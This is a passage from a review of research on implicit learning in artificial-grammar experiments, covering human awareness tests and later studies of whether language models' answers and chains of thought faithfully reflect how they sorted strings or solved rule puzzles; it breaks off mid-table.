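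Perruchet and Pacteau made a similar criticism of the claim that people's knowledge is unconscious. They argued that experimenters had looked for awareness of rules that people may never have used. Reber and Lewis had noted that their own participants often mentioned letter pairs when describing how they did the task, and in 1978 Reber and Allen found that much of what their participants could put into words concerned permitted and forbidden pairs.

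People who sort by similarity can also explain their decisions accurately without describing the grammar. *The Implicit Learning of Structure* (Vokey, 1983) reports six experiments in which people's decisions depended on how closely new strings resembled particular strings they had studied. When Vokey asked them afterwards how they had decided, they mostly said they had gone by similarity. Shared fragments may have produced some of that resemblance, so "it looked like one I had studied" may have been only roughly right. It was still much closer to the knowledge they used than a description of the grammar would have been.

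A participant can give the right kind of reason and still be wrong about why she rejected a string. The one who said "XT looked wrong" might have rejected TXTS because it didn't remind her of any string she had studied, and picked out XT only when asked to explain. If she has studied TTXVPS, the experimenter can test this by showing her TTXTPS, which differs by one letter and contains XT as its only forbidden pair. She should accept it if she sorts by similarity to whole strings and reject it if she sorts by pairs. If she rejects it and also accepts strings like TPPS, she is probably sorting by pairs, and her explanation is probably faithful.

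## What learners can report depends on how they are asked

Many people in these experiments give no reason for their decisions. Reber inferred that they had knowledge they could not report, but that inference depends on whether his questions elicited everything they could report. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes an experiment in which Reber and Allen asked people to justify their decisions while sorting strings. People gave a reason for 821 of 2,000 strings. For the other 1,179, they may have been guessing, or they may have had knowledge that this way of asking did not elicit.

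Perruchet and colleagues noticed that researchers' conclusions tend to vary with their methods. Reber and others who think learners can never report some of what they know ask open questions, which people have to answer from memory, while their critics use tests in which people only have to recognise the right answer.

### Two conditions for a fair test

Shanks and St. John set two criteria that a test of awareness must meet before a poor score can show that the knowledge is unconscious. Under the information criterion, the experimenter must ask about the knowledge that produces the person's performance. Under the sensitivity criterion, the test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Since that is hard to prove, they would accept a test at least as sensitive as the performance test, and they suggest making the two tests as alike as possible apart from the instructions.

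Suppose a greengrocer's apprentice sorts melons by their yellow patch. If she asks him what sugar reading he looks for, her question breaks the first condition, because he goes by the patch. If she asks him a week later how he sorts, with no melon in sight, she probably breaks the second.

Shanks and St. John apply both conditions to an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987). People pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen a target had appeared in. The trials came in groups of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. With long practice, people responded faster on trial 7, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. Nobody could report even one full sequence of positions.

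But people could speed up without knowing a full sequence. If the target was in quarter A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. A person who had noticed only that would have responded faster, but would have received no credit for reporting it. The experiment probably failed the sensitivity criterion too. During the task, people had the screen, the buttons and the latest positions to remind them of what they had learned, but they had none of these when asked for a description.

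### Marking the letters that matter

*A case of syntactical learning and judgment* (Dulany, Carlson and Dewey, 1984) came closer to meeting both conditions. Fifty students studied grammatical strings and then sorted new strings, marking in each the part that made it grammatical or the part that broke the rules. The string stayed in view and they could mark any part of it, so a student who sorted by pairs of letters could mark the pair they had used.

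Each mark implies a rule. For example, a student who accepts VVPS and marks PS is in effect claiming that strings with PS are grammatical. The experimenters calculated each rule's validity, which is how often it would be right across the whole test. If ten test strings contained PS and seven of them were grammatical, the rule's validity would be 0.7. If people sort by the rules they mark, the average validity of a person's marks should equal the share of strings that person sorts correctly.

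The two figures matched, within measurement error. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning: Below the subjective threshold*, add that the figures matched only when the rules took account of the marked letters' position in the string. Dulany and colleagues concluded that each student had a personal set of conscious rules. Many of these rules were imperfect, but they agreed with the experimenter's rule often enough to produce the usual scores.

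Reber, Allen and Regan (1985) objected that a mark may be only a guess. On their view, people decide unconsciously and then mark some letters to justify the decision. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) answered with computer simulations in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*. They calculated that if the marks were guessed justifications, a match as close as the one they found would occur about once in 10 billion experiments.

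That rules out blind guessing. Someone who rejected TXTS on a vague feeling and then marked two neighbouring letters at random would often mark TX or TS, which both occur in grammatical strings, so the implied rules would be poor. But a guess can also be informed. The same vague feeling might make XT look odd once she started searching for something to mark, and her marks would then be as valid as those of a person who had spotted XT first.

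The marks therefore show that people have usable knowledge about parts of strings and that a good question can elicit it, but not that the marked letters caused the decision. The match is also between each person's averages, so it doesn't show which individual marks are faithful. An experimenter could find out by changing the marked letters and seeing whether the person changes her decision.

### Telling a partner how to sort

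Mathews and colleagues (1989) judged people's explanations by how well they helped someone else sort strings. Learners sorted strings over hundreds of trials, with feedback, and after every ten trials they explained to an imaginary partner how to do the task. The experimenters then gave these instructions to people who had not studied any strings. A list of letter pairs could earn credit if it helped those people sort. According to Shanks and St. John, the instructions consisted mainly of permitted pairs and other short sequences, sometimes with their positions.

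Dienes and Berry report that the partners sorted well above chance and improved from block to block much as the learners did. The learners could evidently pass on a lot of what they knew. But the partners never sorted as well as the learners, so either the instructions always left something out or the partners failed to use some of what was in them.

Dienes and colleagues point out that a partner's score can be too high or too low as a measure of the learner's stated rules. If the instructions quote whole strings, the partner may learn from those examples, as the learner did, and score higher than with the rules alone. A partner may also apply good instructions badly. In a study by Stanley and colleagues (1989), people given a rule for controlling a simulated system almost perfectly reached only 60%.

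When learners are asked matters too. Stanley's group also used the partner method with a simulated sugar factory, in which people chose the number of workers needed to reach a target output. Some learners improved suddenly, but their instructions helped partners only if the experimenters collected them about four blocks, or 40 trials, after the improvement.

These learners may have slowly found words for knowledge they were already using, or they may have watched themselves doing well and worked out why, as an observer would. Shanks and St. John raise the second possibility for learning in general and admit that it is difficult to exclude. An explanation reached by self-observation can still be accurate, but that depends on how good an observer the person is.

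### Stating rules and choosing the next letter

Dienes and colleagues applied people's stated rules themselves instead of using partners. In their first experiment, half of the 40 volunteers saw 20 grammatical strings on a screen. The other half saw the same strings in black, mixed with 20 ungrammatical ones in red. Everyone then sorted 50 new strings twice.

The volunteers then gave a free report, in which they described how they had decided and listed any rules they thought the strings followed, even rules they were unsure of. The researchers used each person's rules to sort the test strings, and gave half a mark for any string that no rule covered. Finally, the volunteers took a prompted test. They were given 32 beginnings of strings, each zero to five letters long, and said which of the five letters could come next.

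| Measure | Saw only grammatical strings | Saw both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sorting | 65% | 60% |
| Sorting predicted from freely stated rules | 55% | 52% |
| Correct answers about the next letter | 64% | 60% |
| Sorting predicted from next-letter answers | 63% | 59% |

Six people who had not studied any strings got 50% on the next-letter test, so the trained volunteers were not just picking letters that looked natural.

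If people know some answers and guess the rest, as assumed earlier, the first group's free reports contained about a third of the knowledge they used to sort, and the second group's contained about a fifth. People who stated better rules did not sort better (the correlation was 0.03).

The difficulty of the question could explain much of this shortfall. In a free report, people must recall many small facts at once, without reminders, when they are only half sure of them. The next-letter test presents the facts one at a time. Dienes and colleagues acknowledge that a single store of conscious knowledge could produce both results. They also had to leave out statements too vague to apply, such as the advice to see if sounding the string out makes a word. A volunteer who really sorted that way received no credit for a faithful explanation.

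In a second experiment with 60 volunteers, some people had to call out random digits while they studied. Sorting fell from 69% to 62%, and free report suffered to the same extent. Had the two drawn on separate kinds of knowledge, the digits might well have damaged one more than the other. (Free report starts so close to chance, though, that it can't fall far.)

Shanks and St. John regard the next-letter result as strong evidence that people can consciously retrieve the knowledge they use for sorting. They also cite an analysis in which the next-letter test was more sensitive than sorting. That advantage was marginal in the first experiment, and Dienes and colleagues found it unreliable in the second, but the argument requires only that the two tests be about equally sensitive.

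It also assumes that people answer the test using only knowledge they can report. Someone who is asked whether M can follow VXT may say yes because it feels right, and that feeling may come from the same unreportable knowledge that Reber believed in. Shanks and St. John think this unlikely when people have time to reflect, but they concede that their assumption may be wrong. The alternative is to go back to free report, which may never be sensitive enough. Either side can therefore reject results that count against its view, because a test that people pass may be picking up unconscious knowledge and a test that they fail may not be sensitive enough.

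A prompted test can also measure the wrong knowledge. Chan (1992) replaced the letters with graphic symbols that people found very hard to name. Dienes and Berry report that tests on pairs and on the next symbol then revealed knowledge only of how sequences begin and end, while people's sorting was also sensitive to the middle. This resembles the gap between use and report that Reber was looking for, but the tests may again have failed the information criterion. People may have learned something about the whole sequence, such as its symmetry, which questions about isolated parts would miss.

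### Knowing that a string is grammatical and knowing why

Dienes and Berry accepted that prompted tests bring out most of what people know about letter strings. They proposed testing instead whether people know that they have this knowledge. One measure is whether people are right more often than chance when they say they are guessing. The other is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

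On the first measure, Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995) found that accuracy was well above chance and that about a third of all responses could count as resting on unconscious knowledge. They also had some people call out random digits during the test. This lowered accuracy on decisions that people had some confidence in, but not on those they called guesses, which suggests that the "guesses" are a different kind of decision rather than the same kind made with less confidence.

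Chan used the second measure and found that confidence and accuracy correlated at only 0.20 among people who had memorised strings, but at 0.54 among people who had looked for rules, although the two groups sorted equally well. When memorisers rated letter pairs instead of whole strings, the correlation was 0.47, so they had a much better idea of which pairs they knew than of when they were right about a string. The result depends on the materials, however. Manza and Reber used different strings and found that people were reliably more confident when they were right.

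Both measures rely on people's own standards for reporting confidence. A cautious person who faintly remembers that XT never occurred may call her decision a guess, while a bolder person with the same memory might say she is fairly sure. Some of the knowledge behind "guesses" may therefore be conscious but weak.

Neither measure covers the reasons for a judgment, so Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, separated judgment knowledge from structural knowledge. Fu, Dienes and Fu (2010), in *Can unconscious knowledge allow control in sequence learning?*, describe judgment knowledge as knowing that an item is legal and structural knowledge as knowing why. For example, native speakers of English know that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but most could not say why.

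Dienes and Scott had people say what each decision was based on. The options divide as follows:

| Stated basis | Does the person claim to know that the answer is right? | Does the person claim to know why? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | no | no |
| Intuition | yes | no |
| Memory | yes | yes |
| Rule | yes | yes |

They found that unconscious structural knowledge could lead to either conscious or unconscious judgment knowledge. A person who can't say why a string is grammatical may be quite sure that it is, or may think she is guessing. Fu and colleagues similarly found that people who learned sequences could deliberately control how they used their knowledge of which items were legal, while saying they did not know why those items were.

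Well-placed confidence is evidence of judgment knowledge, which a person can have without any structural knowledge to report. If someone is right nearly every time she says she is sure, her listeners should trust her answers, but they have learned very little about whether to trust her explanations. The last column of the table records only what people claim, and the alien-language experiment showed that they may be unable to support those claims.

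### When a failed test shows nothing

Many claims about unconscious knowledge depend on a null result: people perform above chance on a task but not reliably above chance on a test of awareness. A weak test can easily produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people each know enough to get 55% correct on any two-choice test. Each person sorts 100 strings and answers 20 questions about what they know. The 2,000 sorting decisions will almost always show a reliable effect, but the 400 answers will show one only about half the time. In the other half, the experimenter may report that people learned without awareness, even though they had the same knowledge available on both tests.

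Newell and Shanks (2014) included this kind of weakness in a broader sceptical argument in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. They argued that a test of awareness should be reliable, sensitive, relevant to the behaviour, and given as close to it in time as possible. Relevance and sensitivity correspond to the two criteria from 1994. Newell and Shanks concluded that very little of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions met all four conditions.

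Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016) measured the problem in a neighbouring field, contextual cuing, where people find a target faster when the layout around it repeats. Most studies had reported that people could not recognise the repeated layouts. But when the researchers pooled the results of 73 studies, people scored above chance on the awareness tests by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment needs roughly 80 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and most of these experiments had far fewer.

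Unreliable tests also hide correlations. A test's reliability is the correlation to expect if the same people took it twice, and it limits how strongly the test can correlate with anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If one test has a reliability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, their scores will correlate at only about 0.46 even if what they measure is perfectly correlated. In the experiment by Dienes and colleagues, sorting and next-letter scores correlated at 0.29. Two noisy tests of the same knowledge could easily produce a correlation that low.

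To deal with the problem of null results, Dienes (2014) recommends in *Using Bayes to Get the Most out of Non-significant Results* that researchers compare two hypotheses, one on which people have no awareness and one on which they have about as much as their performance would lead one to expect. The data may favour either hypothesis or may be too weak to decide, and researchers can't tell which from a non-significant result alone. This comparison fixes the inference, but it will also show that some old findings of "no awareness" are inconclusive.

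The criticism applies most strongly to claims that confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because these rest on failing to find a relationship. It applies less to the gap between sorting and freely stated rules, where Dienes and colleagues found a large and reliable difference. The open question there is whether free report was a fair test. Above-chance accuracy on "guesses" is also a positive finding.

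This method has its own statistical weakness, which Shanks described in *Regressive Research* (2017). When an experimenter selects cases that score low on a noisy measure of awareness, some will have scored low by chance. If people's ratings fluctuate, they will label some decisions they partly understood as guesses, and those decisions will raise the accuracy of the whole group of guesses. The digit-calling result is harder to explain this way, because more conscious knowledge among the guesses should have made them more vulnerable to distraction.

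### Where the dispute stands

In 2025, Lavrova and Scolari wrote that the implicit nature of this learning was still debated, and their own results show why. Besides the alien-language findings already described, they compared accuracy at different confidence levels. Half of their students had learned a simpler grammar and half a more complex one. At low confidence, the simpler-grammar group got 52% right and the complex-grammar group 49%, neither reliably above chance. At high confidence, they got 53% and 59%, and only the complex-grammar group's improvement was reliable.

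Lavrova and Scolari infer that this group relied partly on explicit strategies, but none of the students could describe a meaningful pattern. In Dienes and Scott's terms, these students may have had some conscious judgment knowledge but no conscious structural knowledge, so the confidence result need not mean that they followed rules they could have stated. The low-confidence result is also weak evidence against unconscious knowledge, because the lowest rating on the scale was "probably" rather than a guess, and the students scored only four percentage points above chance.

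People describe a rule much more accurately when it is simple. *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning* (2020) describes nine experiments in which 1,337 people learned a sound pattern in invented words. In some of them, a single feature, such as the number of syllables, decided whether a noun was masculine or feminine. Afterwards, people said whether they had looked for a rule and what they thought it was. In eight of the nine experiments, at least under some training conditions, those who stated the rule correctly were better at applying the pattern to new words. Some people with no training in linguistics noticed features of speech sounds and made up names for them.

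Many of the same people said they had used more than one approach, and every condition included both people who reasoned about the pattern and people who went by feel. A group average would hide this variation. One person's free report can therefore be informative and another's nearly empty, even when both had the same training and answered the same questions.

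## Language models sorting artificial-grammar strings

Researchers have given language models versions of Reber's test. They can test the same model thousands of times, have it answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, and question it afterwards, as Reber questioned his participants.

### Answering at once and reasoning first

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) built 100 artificial grammars with six states each and randomly chosen letters. From each grammar they took 15 strings as examples and another 22 as grammatical test strings. They made 22 ungrammatical test strings by replacing one letter of a grammatical string, and checked that the grammar could not generate the result. This gave 4,400 problems.

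Each prompt contained the 15 examples, a statement that a set of rules had generated them, and a question about whether one new string followed the same rules. One version had instructions to answer only yes or no, while the other had instructions to reason first, which led the model to write a chain of thought.

| Model | Correct when answering at once | Correct when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
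| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Five other models all scored lower when they reasoned before answering, by between 2 and 9 percentage points. The weakest of them scored 54% when answering at once, only 4 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

The largest gap that Liu and colleagues report is between two different models. On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered immediately, while o1-preview, which OpenAI built to reason before every answer, scored 57.7%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the comparison because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. The 36-point gap therefore includes the effects of any other differences between the models. GPT-4o itself fell to 62.5% on a set of 440 problems when it reasoned first, which suggests that reasoning accounts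 for much of the gap.

The result for GPT-4o held up when Liu and colleagues varied the test. Making the model's word choice more random changed its scores by about a point at most. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 76.6% with five-state grammars and from 83.7% to 66.5% with four-state grammars. With three-state grammars, it classified every string correctly with or without reasoning.

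### The human precedent

Liu and colleagues chose this task because putting things into words seems to make people worse at it. The experiments in which Reber told people to look for rules don't quite show this, because people looking for rules may study the strings less well. Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artifical Grammar Tasks*, avoided this problem by mentioning the rules only after people had memorised the strings.

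Their participants learned the same 15 strings that Reber and Lewis had used. Ten then spent four minutes writing down the rules they had learned, while 11 others wrote down the rules of a sport. Everyone then sorted 44 new strings twice. Those who had written about the strings averaged 47.7 correct decisions out of 88 (54%), and those who had written about a sport averaged 56.1 (64%). If people know some answers and guess the rest at random, writing about the strings reduced the share they knew from about 27% to 8%.

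Fallshore and Schooler suggest that writing draws attention to what is easy to put into words and away from more useful knowledge that is hard to put into words. Because only 21 people took part, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Each person wrote once and then sorted all the strings from memory, while a model wrote a new chain of thought for every string with all 15 examples in its prompt. Forgetting the examples therefore can't explain why GPT-4o did worse, and the similar results may have different causes.

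### How far letter pairs would go

As with TXTS, replacing one letter often creates a forbidden pair, so a model that used only familiar pairs might do very well on such a test. Fallshore and Schooler also made their ungrammatical strings by replacing one letter, and they printed all their strings, so we can calculate how well this method would do. (Their grammar has the same layout as the small one described earlier, but with the letters in different places.) The 22 grammatical test strings contain only pairs that occur in the 15 studied strings. Of the 22 ungrammatical strings, 16 contain an unfamiliar pair, such as the TP in TPXS, and the other six, such as PTXVV, do not. Someone who rejected only the strings with an unfamiliar pair would get 38 of the 44 right, or 86%. If they also rejected strings whose first pair never began a studied string or whose last pair never ended one, they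 would get 42 right, or 95%.

GPT-4o's 87.5% is thus about what a pair-based sorter might score on a test of this type. The two figures come from different strings, and Liu and colleagues' grammars have more letters, which could make pairs more or less useful. But the score is no reason to think GPT-4o had worked out the table of permitted moves. If it was sorting by pairs, a faithful explanation would be something like "TP does not occur in any of the examples."

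### What the chains of thought can explain

Reasoning in words can lower a model's accuracy, but that doesn't mean the model can't state the knowledge it uses. When GPT-4o answered immediately, the prompt allowed it to write only "yes" or "no", so its 87.5% accuracy came with no explanation to check.

The chains of thought can't fill that gap either, because they belong to a different way of sorting. Asking GPT-4o for reasons first lowered its accuracy by 23 points, so it must have changed at least 23% of the answers that the reasons were supposed to explain. A researcher who wants reasons for the immediate answers has to ask for them afterwards.

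The chains are more relevant to the answers that follow them. Liu and colleagues print one in which GPT-4o wrongly rejects DGBDQC. The stated reason is that DGBDQC has six letters and all the examples have seven, but only six of the 15 examples do. Every letter pair in DGBDQC also occurs in the examples, so a pair-based sorter would have accepted it.

The claim about length is false, but it may still faithfully explain why GPT-4o said no. A researcher could check by correcting that one sentence in the chain and letting the model continue from there. If the answer changed to yes, the mistake about length probably caused the original no.

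Another part of the same chain is less likely to be faithful. GPT-4o lists the letters that can come third and leaves out B, but a few lines later it checks the B in DGBDQC and calls it valid. B is allowed there, since DGBDC is one of the examples, but the model can't have used its own list to decide that. A single chain can evidently contain one statement that the answer follows from and another that the model doesn't use.

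Liu and colleagues also told GPT-4o to reason by finding letter pairs and using them to sort the strings. It scored 68.4%, a little better than with ordinary reasoning but far below its score when answering immediately. A simple program that compared pairs would probably have done much better, so GPT-4o's difficulty was at least partly in carrying out the method, which requires listing dozens of pairs without a mistake. A model could know what to look for and still sort badly when it works through the method in writing.

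### Asking the models how they decided

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, did question models after testing them. They repeated three experiments, originally run on people, with GPT-4o and o3-mini. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before answering, but they set it to reason only briefly.

In the first experiment, the models read short stories containing nine made-up nouns. In one condition, five of the nouns formed their plural with *-ka*, as in *mawgka*, and the other four each had a different ending. In the other condition, only three nouns took *-ka*. The models then filled in the plurals of new nouns, and Ma and Xu asked them how they had chosen the words and what patterns they had noticed. Each model completed each condition 15 times.

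| | GPT-4o, five regular nouns | GPT-4o, three regular nouns | o3-mini, five regular nouns | o3-mini, three regular nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nouns given *-ka* | 42% | 5% | 76% | 57% |
| Runs that said there was a regular pattern | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Runs that correctly named *-ka* as the regular ending | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Ma and Xu scored GPT-4o's explanations against the experimenter's rule, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation misdescribed what GPT-4o did. With three regular nouns, GPT-4o hardly ever used *-ka*, so "I added *-ka*" would have been a false account of most of its answers. With five, it used *-ka* often enough that explanations omitting it were incomplete. Some runs named both *-ka* and *-po* as regular endings. Ma and Xu counted this as wrong, but it would be an accurate description of a run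 that had used both.

The results for o3-mini are more informative because its runs differed. In some, it put *-ka* on every new noun, and in others it rarely used the ending. With three regular nouns, o3-mini used the regular ending more in the runs where it also recognised that ending (a correlation of 0.66), so its reports were some guide to what it had done. However, the stories and the model's own answers were still in the conversation when Ma and Xu asked. If o3-mini had just written *-ka* in most of the blanks, it could name the ending by rereading its answers, as an outside observer could, without any access to how it had chosen them.

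Fifteen runs also provide less independent evidence than 15 people. Ma and Xu used only three orders of the stories, with five runs for each. They set GPT-4o to pick the most probable next word every time, so runs with the same stories in the same order probably gave very similar results.

### A rule that o3-mini stated and one that GPT-4o left out

The second experiment used four-word sentences such as *alt deech erd hift*. The words *alt* and *erd* are markers, and each must come before a word from its own group, such as *deech* for *alt* and *hift* for *erd*. The two halves can come in either order. The models saw 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 more, half of them incorrect. Some of the incorrect sentences had words in the wrong order or two words of the wrong kind together. Others had a mismatched marker in one or both halves, as in *alt hift erd deech*. The experiment was run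 five times for each of four versions of the language.

o3-mini labeled nearly all the sentences incorrect, including the correct ones. When asked how it had judged them, it answered in many runs that it had found no general rule and had accepted only sentences that exactly matched an example. That method is nothing like the experimenter's rule, but it fits the model's labels, because it would reject almost every new sentence.

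A model could also produce these answers by responding "incorrect" out of general caution, then look back over them and come up with the exact-match rule. In at least one run, the model reported instead that it had gone by an overall impression. Including a few of the studied sentences in the test would help decide between these explanations, because a model that looks for exact matches should accept them.

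GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones. In every run it described the difference between markers and other words and got the word order at least partly right, but it never described which markers go with which words. When Ma and Xu told it that a sentence with mismatched markers was incorrect and asked it to correct the sentence, it failed.

GPT-4o apparently used some knowledge that it did not report, even when asked a fairly pointed question. This is close to what Reber claimed about people, although Ma and Xu describe GPT-4o's answers as mirroring how it had sorted the sentences. The rules it stated would allow *alt hift erd deech*. If it had sorted by those rules alone, it should have accepted such sentences about as often as correct ones, but it never accepted any. It must have been sensitive to which words went together, perhaps because *alt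 hift* appeared in none of the examples. This evidence comes from 20 runs of one model.

### Seven questions about a grammar

The third experiment is the closest to Reber's. Ma and Xu took it from *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), in which Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues taught people two small grammars, one with four letters and a harder one with five. Each ungrammatical string again differed from a grammatical one by a single letter. Fifteen people per grammar sorted 480 strings and learned after each one whether they had been right. They became more accurate, but none of them could report any part of the rules when asked.

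Before that request, people answered seven multiple-choice questions about which letters were likely to come first, second and last, which letter could not appear twice in a row, and which letters were likely to follow X or particular pairs, such as XT. People did better for the easier grammar, so those who could not state any rules still showed some knowledge in their answers.

Ma and Xu gave the models 120 strings with the same kind of feedback, then asked the seven questions without offering any options. Both models improved as they went along and learned the easier grammar better, and GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate than o3-mini. Both also answered the questions much better for the easier grammar.

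Alamia and colleagues used the questions to assess people's explicit knowledge, while Ma and Xu call the same questions a test of implicit knowledge. For a model, they may measure neither, because all 120 strings were still in the conversation, each marked as grammatical or not. A model could look at them to find out which letter usually comes first. A correct answer would therefore show that it can describe the strings, but would not show that it had used that fact to sort them. People had no such record to consult, so their correct answers are better evidence of what they had learned during the task, but still don't show what knowledge they had used to sort the strings.

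Ma and Xu also never asked the model why it accepted or rejected a particular string, so it gave no reasons they could check by changing the string.

### Later models

All of these models are now out of date, and no one appears to have published a repeat of either set of experiments on models released in 2026. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a string, so reasoning could now reduce their accuracy less, or not at all. Three later studies address closely related questions but do not settle this one.

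In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared models that learned artificial grammars from examples in the prompt with models that learned them through fine-tuning. They counted a model as successful if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. They made some of the ungrammatical strings by adding, removing or replacing letters in grammatical ones. This test measures what a model has learned without requiring it to say anything, so it can't show whether the model could explain its choices.

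Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the idea that reasoning interferes with learned associations, using somewhat newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. They used words instead of letter strings and measured how often a model paired, for example, men's names with careers and women's names with family. Reasoning greatly reduced these stereotyped pairings in the OpenAI and Claude models but made little difference in the Google and Meta models. It did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, which suggests that reasoning does not weaken learned associations in general.

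*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) is the study closest to Reber's task. It used random grammars with three states and three letters. In one task, the model saw 30 grammatical strings and had to complete a new one. GPT-5, the newest model tested, succeeded 77.9% of the time when asked to answer at once and 75.1% when asked to reason first, a difference well within the margin of error. A simple method that looked only at the last letter and copied what had followed that letter in the examples succeeded 83.3% of the time.

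In the other task, each letter of a sequence came with a label showing whether the string up to that point was grammatical, and the model had to supply the final label. GPT-4o scored 83.7% when it answered immediately and 67.8% when it reasoned first, a drop similar to the one with Liu and colleagues' strings. GPT-5 scored 83.6% both ways. Reasoning may no longer hurt performance, but GPT-5 is a reasoning model and may have reasoned even when the prompt asked for an immediate answer.

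Gupta and colleagues also explained what kind of rule determined the labels, without revealing the rule. With this explanation and room to reason, GPT-5 classified about 97% of the strings correctly. In the string-completion task, one explanation lowered its score to 66.0%, while another, which described the states as rooms in a house connected by doors, raised it to 87.5%. Reasoning seems to help models, like people who look for rules, mainly when they have good information about what kind of rule to look for.

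## Correct answers after a wrong stated rule

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the answer can depend on the chain. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a case in which the answer apparently did not. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B three examples of one list of numbers turning into another. The rule was to keep everything after the first 0, so in one example [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] became [41, 0, 89]. The model then had to write out its reasoning and a short program for the rule before giving the output for [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93].

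The model wrote that the rule picks out each number that is smaller than the one before it, skipping zeros. Its program would have produced 89, 21, 53, 40. But the model answered 53, 40, 93, which is correct. The stated rule was wrong, and almost certainly unfaithful too, because following it would have led to a different list.

### How often the rule and the answer come apart

Zheng and colleagues gave 16 models 8,594 puzzles of this kind from nine collections. The puzzles used lists of numbers, grids of symbols, or invented languages. The models got about 30% right when they answered directly and 25% when they reasoned first, an average difference of 5.1 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms. In the two collections where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap grew as they added more examples.

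Three other models, built to reason at length, did no better on average than the best ordinary model answering directly, although they wrote about 40 times as much text. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better at working out such rules.

To find out where the reasoning goes wrong, Zheng and colleagues used two datasets that let them check a stated rule, the number lists and MiniSCAN. MiniSCAN consists of invented words to translate. Some have a fixed translation, and others are instructions, such as to repeat what came before three times. Six models did two separate tasks. In one, they saw examples and stated the rule. In the other, they received the correct rule and applied it to a new input. The models were worse at stating rules than at applying them.

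On MiniSCAN, the models succeeded at both tasks in only 5.32% of cases. If a right answer required both, they should have been right about that often when they reasoned first, but they were right in 16.65% of cases. For at least two-thirds of those right answers, then, the model had failed at least one of the separate tasks on the same puzzle. On the number lists, the two figures were close.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model reasoning in words also recognises the pattern directly, as it does when it answers at once. To estimate how much this recognition contributes, they looked at two other responses the model had given to each puzzle it solved after reasoning, its stated rule and its direct answer.

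| | Stated rule right | Stated rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | credited to both | credited to direct recognition |
| Direct answer wrong | credited to the written reasoning | left out |

Puzzles credited only to direct recognition outnumbered those credited only to the written reasoning by 7.5 to 1 on the number lists and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN.

### What a separate direct answer leaves open

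We can't tell from these ratios what produced the answers that followed the reasoning, because the direct answers come from different runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 100 puzzles after reasoning. Its direct answers are right on 80 of them and its stated rules on 40, and whether the direct answer is right is independent of whether the rule is. Then 48 puzzles will have a right direct answer and a wrong rule, and eight will have a wrong direct answer and a right rule, a ratio of 6 to 1. The ratio is high only because the direct answers were right more often than the rules, and it would be just as high if all 100 answers given after reasoning had come from the written reasoning.

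The model could have reached the right answer through written reasoning even when its stated rule was wrong. It stated the rule in a separate run, so the reasoning that led to the answer may have contained a better rule. A partly wrong rule can also give the right answer. In one MiniSCAN example from Zheng and colleagues, the correct output is a single word repeated several times, so a mistake about word order could not have made the output wrong.

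Zheng and colleagues call their figures estimates and say that nobody could measure the true shares at scale. The number-list case is better evidence of unstated processing, because the wrong rule and the right answer appear in the same response, but it is only one case.

### Sonnets and countdowns

Accuracy falls when a model reasons in words, even if direct recognition still works. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this happens because the reasoning puts a lot of text between the examples and the answer. To test this, they had six models recite one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, or count down to one from a number between 50 and 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer.

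Distance explains only part of the effect. In two collections, the models did better after filler than after real reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have done some harm as well. The researchers also placed the models' own reasoning, with any final answers removed, before the examples. This improved accuracy substantially, but the models still did better with no reasoning.

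### Changing the chain to see whether the answer changes

These comparisons concern average accuracy. A researcher can test whether a particular answer depends on a chain of thought by altering that chain. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed the tests that later studies build on.

In one of their questions, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its chain of thought to 20% and had it continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The figure in the question was still 24%, so the model must have relied on its chain of thought.

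They also cut chains short after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. The table shows how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where they cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answer changed after a cut | Answer changed after a mistake |
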